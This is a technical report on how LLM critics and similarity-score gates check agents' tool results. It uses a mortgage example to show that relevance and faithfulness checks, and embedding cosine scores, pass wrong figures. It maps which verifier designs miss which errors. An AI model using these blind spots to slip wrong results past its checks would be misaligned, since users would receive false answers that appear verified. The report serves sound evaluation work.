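# Can an LLM critic confirm a tool's result? Similarity scores, self-verification and wrong answers that pass

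## What does a critic do when it checks a tool's output?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a text continues. On its own, it can't access a company's database or today's prices, and it can make mistakes in long calculations. Developers therefore connect language models to tools such as calculators, databases, search engines and simulators. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps and can call such tools. In a tool call, the agent sends an outside program a request with arguments (the values the program needs), and the program returns a result.

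A tool's result may be wrong, so many agent designs include a critic, also called a verifier or evaluator, which decides whether the agent should accept the result, reject it or redo the work. The critic may be a language model or a fixed formula. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents for scientific research, lists the verifier as one of the four standard parts of an agent, along with a planner, a memory and a set of possible actions. In the workflow it describes, the agent keeps planning and acting until the verifier confirms the output, and the user sees the output only after that. It is easy to read a pass as evidence that the answer is right, but how good that evidence is depends on which things the critic compares.

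### One step, from question to decision

Suppose a user wants to know the monthly payment on a $240,000 loan over 30 years at 6% a year, compounded monthly. For a loan with equal instalments the formula is

payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)),

where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. Here P is 240,000, r is 0.005 (6% divided by twelve) and n is 360. The payment comes to $1,438.92.

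The agent picks a loan calculator from its list of tools and enters the amount, the yearly rate and a term of 15 years instead of 30. The calculator can't detect the mistake, so it sets n to 180 and returns $2,025.26, which is correct for a 15-year loan. The agent then answers that the monthly payment on the loan is $2,025.26. If the critic accepts this answer, the user receives a figure that is $586 a month too high. If the critic rejects it, the agent tries again, usually with some feedback about what went wrong.

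*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same sequence in software. It divides the work among four roles, and by default one small model, Qwen3-8B, fills all of them. A planner turns the user's question into an ordered list of steps and asks the user for any missing detail. A router finds the value of each argument in the conversation and writes a request in ordinary language. A wrapper around the tool translates that request into formal arguments, converts types and units where necessary, and runs the tool. It then returns the arguments it used, the result and a one-sentence summary. A verifier issues a pass or a fail. After a fail, it sends a diagnosis to the planner, which replans, up to three times.

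The verifier loop raised the average pass rate on ToolBench, a benchmark of requests to real web services, from 47.6% to 75.1%. Most of the gain came from the second and third retries, and a limit of five retries added only 0.2 points. On NESTFUL, a benchmark in which the output of one call feeds the next, the share of tasks that reached the right final answer rose from 33% to 75%. These figures describe the whole system. To judge how far a pass can be trusted, we would also need to know how many of the remaining NESTFUL failures occurred because the retries ran out and how many because the verifier passed a wrong result.

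### Relevance, fidelity and correctness

The wrong loan answer has relevance, because it addresses the user's question about a monthly loan payment. It also has fidelity, because it repeats the calculator's figure to the cent. It lacks correctness, because the true monthly payment is $1,438.92.

An answer can also be correct without being faithful to the tool, for example if the agent had ignored the calculator and written $1,438.92 from its own working. Whether a faithful answer is correct depends on whether the tool's result was right for the question.

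Software for evaluating language models makes similar distinctions, under slightly different names. LlamaIndex, an open-source library for connecting language models to documents, defines correctness as agreement with a reference answer, faithfulness as agreement with the retrieved passages, and relevancy as a match between the response and its sources. Only correctness requires a reference answer already known to be right. A user who had that answer would hardly need the tool call, so the checks that are easiest to run in practice do not measure correctness.

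The mistaken loan term is one of several ways a wrong number can reach the user. The table shows six of them, worked out for the same loan.

| Where the error enters | What happens | Figure in the answer | Same as the tool's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent calls a calculator for interest-only loans | $1,200.00 | Yes |
| Wrong argument | The agent enters 15 years instead of 30 | $2,025.26 | Yes |
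| Wrong unit | The agent enters 6% as the monthly rate | $14,400.00 | Yes |
| Wrong data | The calculator takes a rate of 6.5% from an outdated table | $1,516.96 | Yes |
| Tool defect | The calculator assumes payment at the start of each month | $1,431.76 | Yes |
| Copying error | The agent swaps two digits of a correct result | $1,483.92 | No |

All six errors are silent, meaning the wrong figure arrives in a valid format and without an error message. Comparing the answer with the tool's output would expose only the copying error. Checking whether the figure is plausible helps only in some cases. A person would probably question $14,400 a month, but nobody would notice by eye that the calculator with the payment-date defect is off by half a percent.

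Several of these errors can enter Jin and colleagues' design at obvious points. The planner chooses the tool, the router supplies the argument values, the wrapper converts units, and the one-sentence summary restates the result in words. A language model performs each of these steps, and the verifier runs after all of them.

### Threshold gates

The kind of critic that needs the least computation is a threshold gate, which accepts a result when its score passes a fixed cutoff. The score is often a similarity score computed from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts. Cosine similarity, for example, measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction.

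Code hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) includes a simple example of a critic. A small embedding model encodes the user's question, the agent's answer and a set of source documents. The critic rejects the answer if its similarity to the question is below 0.5, or if its similarity to the closest document is below 0.3. It also scores the answer for coherence. After a rejection, the code returns feedback for another attempt. After three retries, it releases the answer anyway, with a list of suspected problems.

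If the loan answer went through this gate, with the calculator's output in place of the documents, the gate would compare it with the question as a rough test of relevance and with the calculator's output as a rough test of fidelity. The $2,025.26 answer is both relevant to the question and faithful to the output. The file's only test of factual accuracy is a commented-out line that the programmer marked as optional, for use with a fact-checking library. An answer that fails because it strays from the question triggers a message that it seems to contain information missing from the documents, so the next attempt may try to fix the wrong fault. The function that makes the comparison uses the question without receiving it as an input and would stop with an error, so the code is best read as a design.

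A more elaborate arrangement comes from biology. Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues (2026), in *BIOGEN*, built a system that explains what groups of bacterial genes have in common. It retrieves research abstracts and protein records, has a language model write an interpretation, and passes the text to three critics:

- The Evidence-Strict Critic applies rules to check the text against the identifiers of the retrieved sources, with a cutoff of 0.7.
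- The Semantic Critic scores how well the text agrees with the retrieved evidence, with a cutoff of 0.6.
- The Adversarial Critic probes for unsupported claims, with a cutoff of 0.5.

The mean of the three scores gives a confidence value, and a majority vote decides whether the system flags the interpretation as reliable.

The Semantic Critic compares the interpretation with the evidence, without reference to a user question, so it tests something close to what this report calls fidelity. Hossain and colleagues averaged the three critics' scores instead of taking the minimum, so that one critic's objection could not overrule the other two. That is defensible for a page of biological interpretation, where each critic looks at a different aspect of a loose text. It is a poor rule for checking a loan payment, where a single mismatch, such as between a 15-year and a 30-year term, should be enough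 to reject the result.

The BIOGEN evaluation also shows that text can closely resemble the evidence without being traceable to it. On the main *Salmonella* dataset, the highest-scoring of four rival agent frameworks reached an embedding similarity of 0.841 to the retrieved evidence, compared with 0.715 for BIOGEN. But at least 30% of each rival's interpretations contained no verifiable source identifier, while all of BIOGEN's contained one. An identifier gives readers a source to look up, though the paper acknowledges that it does not prove the claim.

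### Language models that write a score

Two kinds of critic are easy to confuse, and BIOGEN describes its Semantic Critic as both. One passage describes it as using embedding-based similarity, and another as a language model that judges the text and writes out a score. Either version produces a number between 0 and 1 that can be compared with the same cutoff of 0.6. But an embedding similarity comes from a fixed calculation on two texts, while a language model generates its score as text, which depends on the instructions and how the model interprets them. Hossain and colleagues warn that their critics' scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the interpretation is correct.

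A critic's instructions can combine properties that would be better rated separately. Microsoft's *RelevanceEvaluator.cs*, a file in its .NET code, contains a prompt for a language model to rate a response's relevance on a numbered scale. A 1 means the response is unrelated to the question, and a 2 means it attempts an answer but is factually wrong based on the information provided. A low rating may therefore mean that the response is off topic, or that it is on topic but false. In principle, the model could give the loan answer a low rating for being wrong. But it would first have to find the mistake, and if the information provided is the calculator's output, the answer of $2,025.26 matches it.

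### Language models that reach a verdict

Other critics have a language model decide directly whether to accept an output, without a score and with or without written reasons. *Evaluation Query Engine Tool*, a worked example in the LlamaIndex documentation, wraps such an evaluator around a tool that answers questions about a company's finances. If the evaluator rejects an output, the agent receives only a notice that the tool failed evaluation.

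In the example, a user asks for the 2021 revenue growth of Lyft, the ride-hailing company. The agent has one tool for Lyft's annual report and another for Uber's, and it sends the question to both. The evaluator correctly rejects the Uber tool's output. It accepts the Lyft tool's output, which gives the revenue growth as $3,208,323, and the agent repeats that figure to the user.

The figure is wrong. According to Lyft (2022), revenue rose from $2.4 billion in 2020 to $3.2 billion in 2021, an increase of about $0.8 billion, or 36%. The number in the answer matches the company's total revenue for the year in thousands of dollars, so the tool reported a total as if it were an increase and also dropped the unit.

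Yet the evaluator did what its designers intended. According to the documentation, the output will pass "because it contains Lyft's financials", which is a test of topic. LlamaIndex's *defaultRelevancyEvalPrompt* documents the TypeScript version of the library's default instruction for this check, which has the model answer YES or NO on whether the response is in line with the context. A figure taken from the annual report is in line with that context, and the instruction doesn't tell the model to check that the figure measures growth.

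The verifier of Jin and colleagues has a more demanding brief. Its prompt sets four criteria, and a failure on any one of them fails the result:

- **Task completion:** the result meets the objective of the step in the plan.
- **Argument consistency:** the arguments fit the user's original intent and the tool's schema, its formal description of permitted inputs and outputs.
- **Execution validity:** the tool ran without errors and returned a value in the expected format.
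- **Constraint satisfaction:** the outcome respects limits such as access permissions and business rules.

The loan answer would meet the last two criteria, since the calculator ran, returned a dollar amount, and broke no rule. It might also pass task completion, because the step was meant to produce a monthly payment. Argument consistency is the criterion meant for this kind of mistake, because it has the critic examine the request that produced the number. The Oak Ridge gate has no such criterion.

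Whether the verifier can apply that criterion depends on its inputs. According to its prompt, it receives the execution result, the matching step of the plan and the tool's schema, but not the user's question, although two of the criteria refer to what the user wanted. If the planner wrote "30-year loan" into the step, the verifier can compare that with the 15 among the returned arguments and fail the result. If the planner left the term out or wrote it as 15 years, nothing in the verifier's inputs contradicts the 15. In the code in LlamaIndex's *Usage Pattern (Response Evaluation)*, the relevancy evaluator does receive the question, along with the response and the retrieved passages, but not the arguments behind a calculation. To catch the wrong loan term by comparison without relying on the plan, a critic needs both the question and the arguments.

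Retries have the same limits. One LlamaIndex query engine combines the original question, the failed response and the evaluator's feedback into a new question, and repeats this up to a set number of times. This loop can repair an answer that the critic has rejected. Once the critic accepts the loan answer, however, it goes straight to the user, regardless of the retry limit.

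## What does a similarity score measure?

What a pass from a threshold gate shows depends on how the software computes the score, and on which two texts it compares.

### How embedding models learn what is similar

An embedding usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no programmer decides what each one stands for. The embedding model learns to produce them by training on examples of texts that belong together, such as a search query and a page that answers it.

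Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, describe this training for a family of models that remains among the strongest. When Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues (2026) compared public benchmark results for their paper *Giga-Embeddings*, the largest Qwen3 model came first on English and multilingual tasks, and their own models follow much the same recipe. Each training example consists of a query, a document that is relevant to it and several documents that are not. The model embeds them all, and the training software measures the similarity between the query and each document. It then adjusts the model to reduce a quantity known as the contrastive loss. In simplified form, the loss for one query is

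loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the query's similarity to the relevant document, each s⁻ is its similarity to an irrelevant one, and τ is a small constant that controls how much a given gap counts. The loss is close to zero when the relevant document scores well above all the others. Training therefore moves a query and its relevant document closer together and pushes the irrelevant documents away.

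Most of the irrelevant documents require no search. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that training software processes examples in batches and, for each query, can treat the documents that belong to the other queries in the batch as irrelevant. This might pair a query about mortgages with a passage about bird migration, which is easy to recognize as irrelevant. Developers therefore add "hard negatives", documents that resemble the query in wording or subject but don't answer it.

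After millions of such examples, texts that people use in similar ways and on similar subjects end up with similar embeddings.

### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

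Real embeddings are too long to work through by hand, so here are four invented ones with three numbers each:

- the question about the loan: (2, 1, 2)
- the correct answer: (1, 2, 2)
- a wrong answer that differs only in its figure: (1, 2, 2.1)
- a sentence about the weather: (2, −2, −1)

The dot product of the question and the correct answer is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Both lists have length 3, so their cosine is 8/9, or 0.889. The wrong answer has a dot product of 8.2 with the question and a length of 3.068, so its cosine is 8.2/(3×3.068), or 0.891. The weather sentence scores 0. In this example, cosine easily separates the weather sentence from the ones about the loan, but it scores the wrong answer slightly above the correct one. If the wrong answer's last number were 1.9 instead of 2.1, its score would be 0.886, just below the correct answer's.

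Doubling every number in a list leaves its cosine with any other list unchanged. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, warns that this loses information when the length of a list matters, for example when it records the strength of a patient's response to treatment. The embedding of a sentence about $2,000, however, isn't twice as long as that of the same sentence about $1,000. If an embedding records the amount at all, it can do so in its direction, which cosine takes into account, so ignoring length isn't why cosine would miss a wrong amount.

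### Counting shared words

Word-overlap scores need no trained model. The Jaccard index counts the different words that two texts share and divides by the number of different words that appear in either text. Consider these three sentences:

- What is the monthly payment on the loan?
- The monthly payment on the loan is $1,438.92.
- The monthly payment on the loan is $2,025.26.

The question and the correct answer share six words: "the", "monthly", "payment", "on", "loan" and "is". Only the question contains "what", and only the answer contains the figure, so there are eight different words in all and the index is 6/8, or 0.75. The wrong answer also scores 0.75, because neither answer's figure appears in the question and each counts as one unmatched word.

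The two answers also have an index of 0.75 with each other. Suppose the agent had instead given the correct answer as "You would owe $1,438.92 each month". Of the twelve different words in this sentence and the first correct answer, the two share only the figure, so their index is 0.08. By this measure, the false answer is much closer to the correct one than a true restatement is. Frias (2026) found nearly the same contrast in a set of test texts in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, where reversals of meaning averaged about 0.72 with the original and faithful rewrites averaged about 0.06.

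### Generating questions from the answer

Ragas, an open-source library for evaluating language model applications, computes a less direct score. According to its current documentation page, *Response Relevancy*, a language model writes questions that the answer would fit, three by default. An embedding model then embeds these questions and the user's own question. The score is the average cosine similarity between the user's question and the generated ones.

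The final comparison is therefore between questions, which may not include the answer's figure. Both loan answers would naturally lead to the question "What is the monthly payment on the loan?", so both would get the same high score. According to the documentation, the metric shows how well an answer matches the intent of the question "without evaluating factual accuracy".

In the documentation's example, a user asks when the first Super Bowl took place, and the answer, which gives the correct date in January 1967, scores 0.917. A second version adds a passage that confirms the date, but the score stays the same because the formula doesn't use the passage. An answer with the year 1976 would probably lead to the same generated questions. The metric is based on the idea that a reader can probably reconstruct a question from an answer that correctly addresses it. That is plausible, but being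 able to reconstruct the question doesn't show that the answer is correct.

The wrong loan term might lower the score if the answer mentioned it. From "The payment on a 15-year loan is $2,025.26", the language model might generate a question about 15-year loans, which differs a little from a question about 30-year loans. An answer that left out the term would hide the mistake and might score higher.

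AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the metric, describes another rule that sets the score to 0 if the model marks the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question. "I could not calculate the payment" would then score 0, while a definite but wrong figure would score high. An agent that retries until it passes could therefore end up giving a wrong figure instead of admitting that the calculation failed.

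### Scores that a language model writes

When a language model writes the score, the score's meaning depends on the model's instructions and the texts it receives. DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* describes a metric in which a language model rates how relevant an answer is to the question and gives a reason. The metric needs only the question and the answer, not a reference answer.

Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* documents two ratings that compare the answer with another text. For "answer accuracy", a language model compares the answer with a reference and gives it 0, 2 or 4 points. It then repeats the rating with the two texts swapped, and the software converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. For "response groundedness", the model gives 0, 1 or 2 points for how well the retrieved text supports the answer. If we treat the calculator's output as the retrieved text, the wrong loan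 answer should get full marks for groundedness, because the output contains $2,025.26. With $1,438.92 as the reference, the same answer should get 0 for accuracy.

Similar names can make this difference easy to miss. In *Metrics*, an older index of the Ragas library, "answer_relevancy" compares the answer with the question, while "answer_similarity" compares it with the correct answer. The table groups the scores by the texts they compare.

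| Texts compared | Examples | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Cosine or word overlap between the two; answer relevancy in Ragas or DeepEval | The answer is probably about what the question asks (relevance) |
| Answer and tool output | Cosine or word overlap between the two; response groundedness in Ragas | The answer resembles the output or, if the model checked the figures, repeats it (fidelity) |
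| Answer and reference | Cosine or word overlap between the two; answer accuracy in Ragas | The answer resembles the correct answer or, if the model checked the figures, agrees with it (correctness) |

### Why a question-answer score can't check a calculation

A question does not contain its answer. The loan question gives an amount, a rate and a term, but the figure $1,438.92 appears nowhere in it, and the only way to get it is to do the calculation.

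Two answers that differ only in their digits are nearly the same text, so an embedding model will usually give them nearly the same embedding. Even an edit that reverses the meaning can have little effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long sentence from US federal regulations, which says that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may not be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original. Changing it to "may very well be available", which keeps the basic meaning, gave a lower similarity, 0.96. This is only one sentence and one embedding model.

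Two answers with nearly the same embedding must have nearly the same similarity to the question. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the difference between the two scores can't exceed the distance between answers a and b, which is √(2 − 2 × cos(a, b)). If the answers have a cosine of 0.98 to each other, their similarity to any question can differ by at most 0.2. If the cosine is 0.999, the limit is 0.045. The actual difference is usually smaller. For the invented loan embeddings, it is 0.002, and the limit is 0.024. A fixed cutoff will therefore accept both answers or reject both, unless it falls in the narrow gap between their scores.

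Even a tiny gap would be useful if the correct answer always scored higher. That would require the question's embedding to encode the result of the loan formula, because an embedding model processes each text separately and embeds the question without access to either answer. Otherwise, the question would be closer to $1,438.92 than to $2,025.26 only by luck.

The usual training does not require this, because a model can learn to reject a passage about bird migration, or about a different kind of loan, without calculating anything. A copy of the relevant document with one wrong figure would be the ideal training example, but ordinary document collections contain few of these, and some developers would filter them out. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models for searching images of pages, keeps a hard negative only if its similarity to the query is below 95% of the relevant document's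 similarity. It uses this filter because a closer match is often another relevant document that nobody has labelled, but the filter would also remove most copies with a wrong figure. Zhang and colleagues use a looser filter, which ignores a negative only when it scores more than 0.1 above the relevant document, so it would keep such copies if the training data contained them.

### Could a stronger embedding model learn it?

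The argument rests on what training rewards, so it can't rule out that a strong model picks up some of this ability anyway, and there is some evidence that models do. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that even the simple word embeddings of the time accurately encoded the size of numbers up to 1,000. Many newer embedding models start from large language models, which have already learned some arithmetic. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found these somewhat better than older types at choosing between two answers that differ only in a number, though the average over all models was close to guessing. Frias found that the strongest models could partly separate reversals from paraphrases when word overlap was held equal.

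But the loan question requires much more than a sense of size. In Deng and colleagues' test, the question includes a threshold and the correct answer lies on the right side of it, so the model only has to compare two numbers already in the texts. The embedding of the loan question would have to reflect the outcome of 360 monthly payments at compound interest, precisely enough for $1,438.92 to score higher than $1,431.76, the figure from the calculator that assumes payment at the start of each month.

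Similarity scores are more likely to track correctness for well-known facts. Training data may well pair a question about the first Super Bowl with a passage that contains the year 1967, and a model could learn to place the two together. The model is unlikely to have seen the right payment for an arbitrary loan amount, rate and term, and it can't have seen a price that changed this morning.

A developer could also write training examples with wrong figures. Even if this taught the model to calculate loan payments while embedding the question, the similarity score would depend on that hidden calculation mixed with everything else the embedding records about the text. It would be simpler to have a model write out its own figure and subtract it from the calculator's.

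Zhang and colleagues trained rerankers alongside their embedding models. These are language models that read a query and a document together and score the document by how likely the next word is to be "yes" rather than "no". A reranker can compare details across the two texts instead of relying on an embedding made in advance. But it is trained on labels for whether a document is relevant, and a document that gives the wrong payment is still relevant to a question about the payment.

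### When the correct answer is available

The argument changes when one of the two texts is a reference answer, because that text contains the correct value. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, compares language models' answers with an answer key and tests how well similarity agrees with a judge's verdicts. It measures this agreement by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. Embedding similarity scored 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the model that wrote the answers. Word overlap that gives more weight to rare words scored 0.79 to 0.88. These scores are useful for ranking, but at an AUROC of 0.86, an incorrect answer still outranks a correct one in about one comparison in seven.

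Similarity scores can be less informative for longer texts. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests whether language models recognize particular people and projects. Responses that showed recognition had an average embedding similarity of 0.88 to a correct reference text, while those that did not, excluding refusals, averaged 0.80. The two groups overlapped so heavily that no cutoff could separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist can be wrong in every detail and still resemble the true one, because both describe a career in the same field. The medical study avoided some of this problem by embedding only the short phrase after the word "Answer", which left less shared subject matter to raise the score.

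When the answer is a number and a reference value is available, an embedding is unnecessary. Subtracting the reference from the answer gives the size of the error, which no similarity score can do. An embedding is also unnecessary when the critic checks the answer for errors in copying the tool's output, since software can compare the digits exactly.

### Why scores from different models aren't comparable

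A cosine of 0.7 can mean a close match in one model and no relation in another. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the average cosine between random pairs of texts for nineteen models. Among models trained to compare texts, it was 0.016 for all-mpnet-base, 0.31 for BGE-large and 0.70 for E5-large. It was 0.996 for GPT-2, an older language model without that training. If a developer switched the Oak Ridge gate to E5-large, an average pair of unrelated texts would clear both of the gate's cutoffs, 0.5 and 0.3.

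The contrastive loss helps explain the differences. If we add 0.3 to every similarity in the formula, the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor and the loss stays the same. Training therefore rewards the gaps between scores, whatever their general level. Kolodin and colleagues set τ to 0.02, and at that value a lead of 0.1 makes the relevant document's term about 148 times as large as an irrelevant document's. A model can therefore have a low loss even when all its scores are in a narrow band. A high general level also doesn't make a model bad at ranking. E5-large is among the models for which Parupudi found that none of the eighteen alternative measures was better than cosine by a useful margin.

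Similarity scores also vary with the kind of text compared. With the small model all-MiniLM-L6, Parupudi's random pairs had an average similarity of 0.018. In *From Small to Large*, which used the same model, the average similarity between a medical answer and the key to a random other question was 0.100. Kersting and colleagues had to change their cosine cutoff between collections, using 0.80 to detect unsupported answers about federal regulations and 0.58 to detect new material in a library of books.

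## Why can the score stay high when the number is wrong?

If two answers are identical except for one figure, their similarity scores can differ only as much as the embeddings capture that difference. Several experiments have measured how well embedding models capture differences in numbers. The form in which a model receives a number partly explains the results.

### How a number enters the model

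An embedding model receives "1,438.92" as pieces of text, not as a quantity. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a stored list of numbers for each token. Its layers then adjust each list based on the surrounding tokens. A typical model then combines the lists into one embedding for the whole text, often by averaging them.

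Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pieces that most often occur side by side in ordinary text. This works well for words, but Ni (2026) explains in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* why it causes trouble with numbers. A tokenizer might keep 12345 as a single token because it is common, but cut 12346 into 123 and 46. The model then gets quite different tokens for two numbers that differ by one. 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". Ni blames this split for language models' well-known mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9, since 11 is larger than 9. The stored lists don't supply the order either, because nothing in the design places the token for 10 between those for 9 and 11.

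A model can still learn something about the size of numbers from its training. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested this with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal values. Using one layer of the language model Mistral-7B, the probe predicted the logarithm of a number's size almost perfectly when the test used plain decimals and scientific notation, but it explained only about half of the variation for numbers in real scientific papers. A probe can also be very accurate over a wide range of sizes and still miss the difference between a correct loan payment and a slightly wrong one, because such a small difference barely changes the logarithm. On the test's base-2 scale, 2,000 and 20,000 are 3.3 apart, but $1,438.92 and $1,431.76 are only 0.007 apart.

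Even a number that the model represents well may have little effect on the similarity score. Fujimaki and Kato (2026) discuss this problem in *NumColBERT*. They focus on ColBERT, a type of search model that keeps a separate embedding for every token and adds up the best matches. A numerical condition usually takes up one or two tokens of a query, so strong matches among the other words can easily outweigh it. They add that the embeddings of "2,000" and "20,000" may be almost indistinguishable. The problem is presumably no smaller in a model that condenses the whole text into one embedding. Frias includes changed quantities and negation among the edits that swap or insert a token and leave the other words unchanged.

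### Two answers that differ only in a number

Deng and colleagues designed a test to isolate the effect of the number. They started with 545 questions about financial data, each containing one threshold, such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" A language model wrote an opposite version of each question, with "below" in place of "above". The researchers drew 1,000 questions from this pool, half of each kind. The language model then wrote two answers to each question that differed only in the number, such as a ratio of 220 and one of 180. An embedding model passed an item if the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question.

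The researchers ran 13 embedding models on the original questions and on 17 versions with the numbers in other formats. Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Models built from large language models averaged 56% and older types 51%. The table shows the results for some of the formats.

| Number format | Example | Average of 13 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit after "0." | 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% |
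| One digit with the word "percentage" | 8 percentage | 60.6% | 71.0% |
| One-digit integer | 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Two-digit integer | 77 | 52.5% | 55.2% |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Three-digit integer | 719 | 50.6% | 53.9% |
| Integer with a comma | 3,035 | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Four-digit integer | 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% |

With 1,000 questions, a model that guessed would score between about 47% and 53% nineteen times out of twenty. Most of the results for longer numbers fall in that range, and the few that exceed it do so by less than a point. The two highest scores in the study, 74.2% for NV-Embed-v2 and 71.0% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, are clearly better than chance, but both models still ranked the wrong answer first in more than a quarter of the questions.

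Accuracy fell as the number of significant figures rose. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (2026) similarly reports that embeddings reflected a number's value less well the more decimal places it had. This is a problem for checking tool results because a calculator is most useful for figures such as $1,438.92, which has six significant figures, a comma and two decimal places.

Accuracy was also much higher for "above" questions than for "below" questions. A model could show this gap without understanding "above" better. If it always gave the larger figure the higher score, it would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

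Tokenization explains only part of the weakness. When Deng and colleagues wrote the numbers out in words, which tokenizers handle more consistently, most models improved only slightly. Training on financial texts didn't clearly help either, since the adapted model did no better than the model it came from. Removing the surrounding text had a more general effect. Most models became more accurate when the question was only "Which number is above 200?" and the answers were "220" and "180". In another test, the researchers inserted each number from 1 to 1,000 into a sentence about a shareholder and compared the sentences for neighbouring numbers. The similarities were bunched just below 1, much more tightly than those between the bare numbers.

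### Measurements with a known distance

Checking whether 220 satisfies "above 200" gives only a yes or no, but physical measurements allow a finer test because we know exactly how far apart any two of them are. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 embedding models, including several released in 2026, on short phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters". The phrases covered lengths, masses, volumes and times, over ranges that included 0 to 10, −100 to 100 and 1 to 100,000. If a model's similarities tracked the real quantities, 2 metres would always be more similar to 2.5 metres than to 7 metres.

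They scored the models by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing gives. The models averaged 35.8, which means they ranked about 68% of pairs correctly. The best model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 50.3, or about 75% of pairs. Newer and larger models had no clear advantage. LaBSE, an older model made for matching translations, came second, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding scored slightly lower than the 0.6-billion one.

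The two models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely scored 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, and the same happened with kilograms, litres and seconds. The figures 2.5 and 7.5 look alike because both end in ".5", while 3 has no decimal part.

To test how general this was, they took 50 random integers and 50 random decimals and compared the models' similarity scores with the true difference between the numbers and with their Levenshtein distance. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one written number into the other. They also calculated it using tokens instead of characters. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity followed the written form more closely than the value. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the correlation was 0.37 with the written form and 0.18 with the value. For Google's embeddinggemma-300m,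 it was 0.52 and 0.03.

The Qwen3 tokenizer splits every number into single digits, so it avoids the irregular cuts that Ni describes. The Qwen3 models still followed a number's written form more than its value, so better tokenization alone doesn't seem to be enough. Opitz and Michail suspect that the contrastive training objective is the cause. They add that attention to digits is often useful, for example when a search involves product codes, dates or version numbers.

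Unit conversion was also unreliable. A measurement and its exact equivalent, such as 1 metre and 100 centimetres, should have a similarity close to 1 whatever the size of the quantity. No pair of units met that standard in either model. Seconds and milliseconds came closest, reaching about 0.9 in the small Qwen3 model. In the other model, all-mpnet-base-v2, similarity between equivalent measurements dropped sharply as the quantities grew.

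### Is the number missing, or does cosine ignore it?

Low scores on these tests could mean that an embedding barely records the number, or that it records the number but the number has little effect on the cosine, which treats every position in the embedding alike. In the second case, a developer could fix the gate by replacing the cosine comparison and keeping the embedding model.

Opitz and Michail tested this by training a linear probe to predict the distance between two measurements from the differences between their embeddings. The probe could give more weight to any positions that carried information about quantity. On held-out measurements, the average tau rose only from 33.4 to 36.4, and no model reached 52. The largest gain was 12 points, but five models got worse.

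A different probe gives a more favourable picture. Deng and colleagues fitted a linear formula that reads the number from an answer's embedding. They concluded that this worked better for the older types of model, but their figures seem to show the opposite. All 13 of their values for adjusted R², a measure of fit that normally can't exceed 1, are above 1. This happens when an embedding has more positions than there are test sentences, and a higher value then means a worse fit. With their 300 test sentences, the standard formula gives an ordinary R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the models built from large language models, and below zero for two of the five older models.

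A probe trained on hundreds of similar sentences can recover a fair estimate of the number in a sentence from its embedding. But neither plain cosine similarity nor a simple reweighting gives a reliable comparison of two quantities.

### What this means for a tool's result

Suppose a gate compares the agent's answer with a text that contains the correct loan payment, $1,438.92. The table lists wrong payments for the same loan, with the size of each error and the Levenshtein distance from the correct figure.

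| Wrong figure | Cause | Error | Characters to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,483.92 | Two digits swapped | $45.00 | 2 |
| $1,431.76 | Payment assumed at the start of each month | $7.16 | 3 |
| $1,516.96 | Outdated interest rate | $78.04 | 4 |
| $1,200.00 | Interest-only calculator | $238.92 | 5 |
| $14,400.00 | Yearly rate entered as monthly | $12,961.08 | 5 |
| $2,025.26 | Term of 15 years instead of 30 | $586.34 | 6 |

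$14,400.00 is the same Levenshtein distance from the correct figure as $1,200.00, although its error is 54 times as large. Embedding models don't calculate this distance, and their similarities follow it only loosely, so the table can't predict actual scores. But it shows why a large error needn't lower the similarity more than a small one. In a full sentence, where most of the wording stays the same, all six figures may score close to 1.

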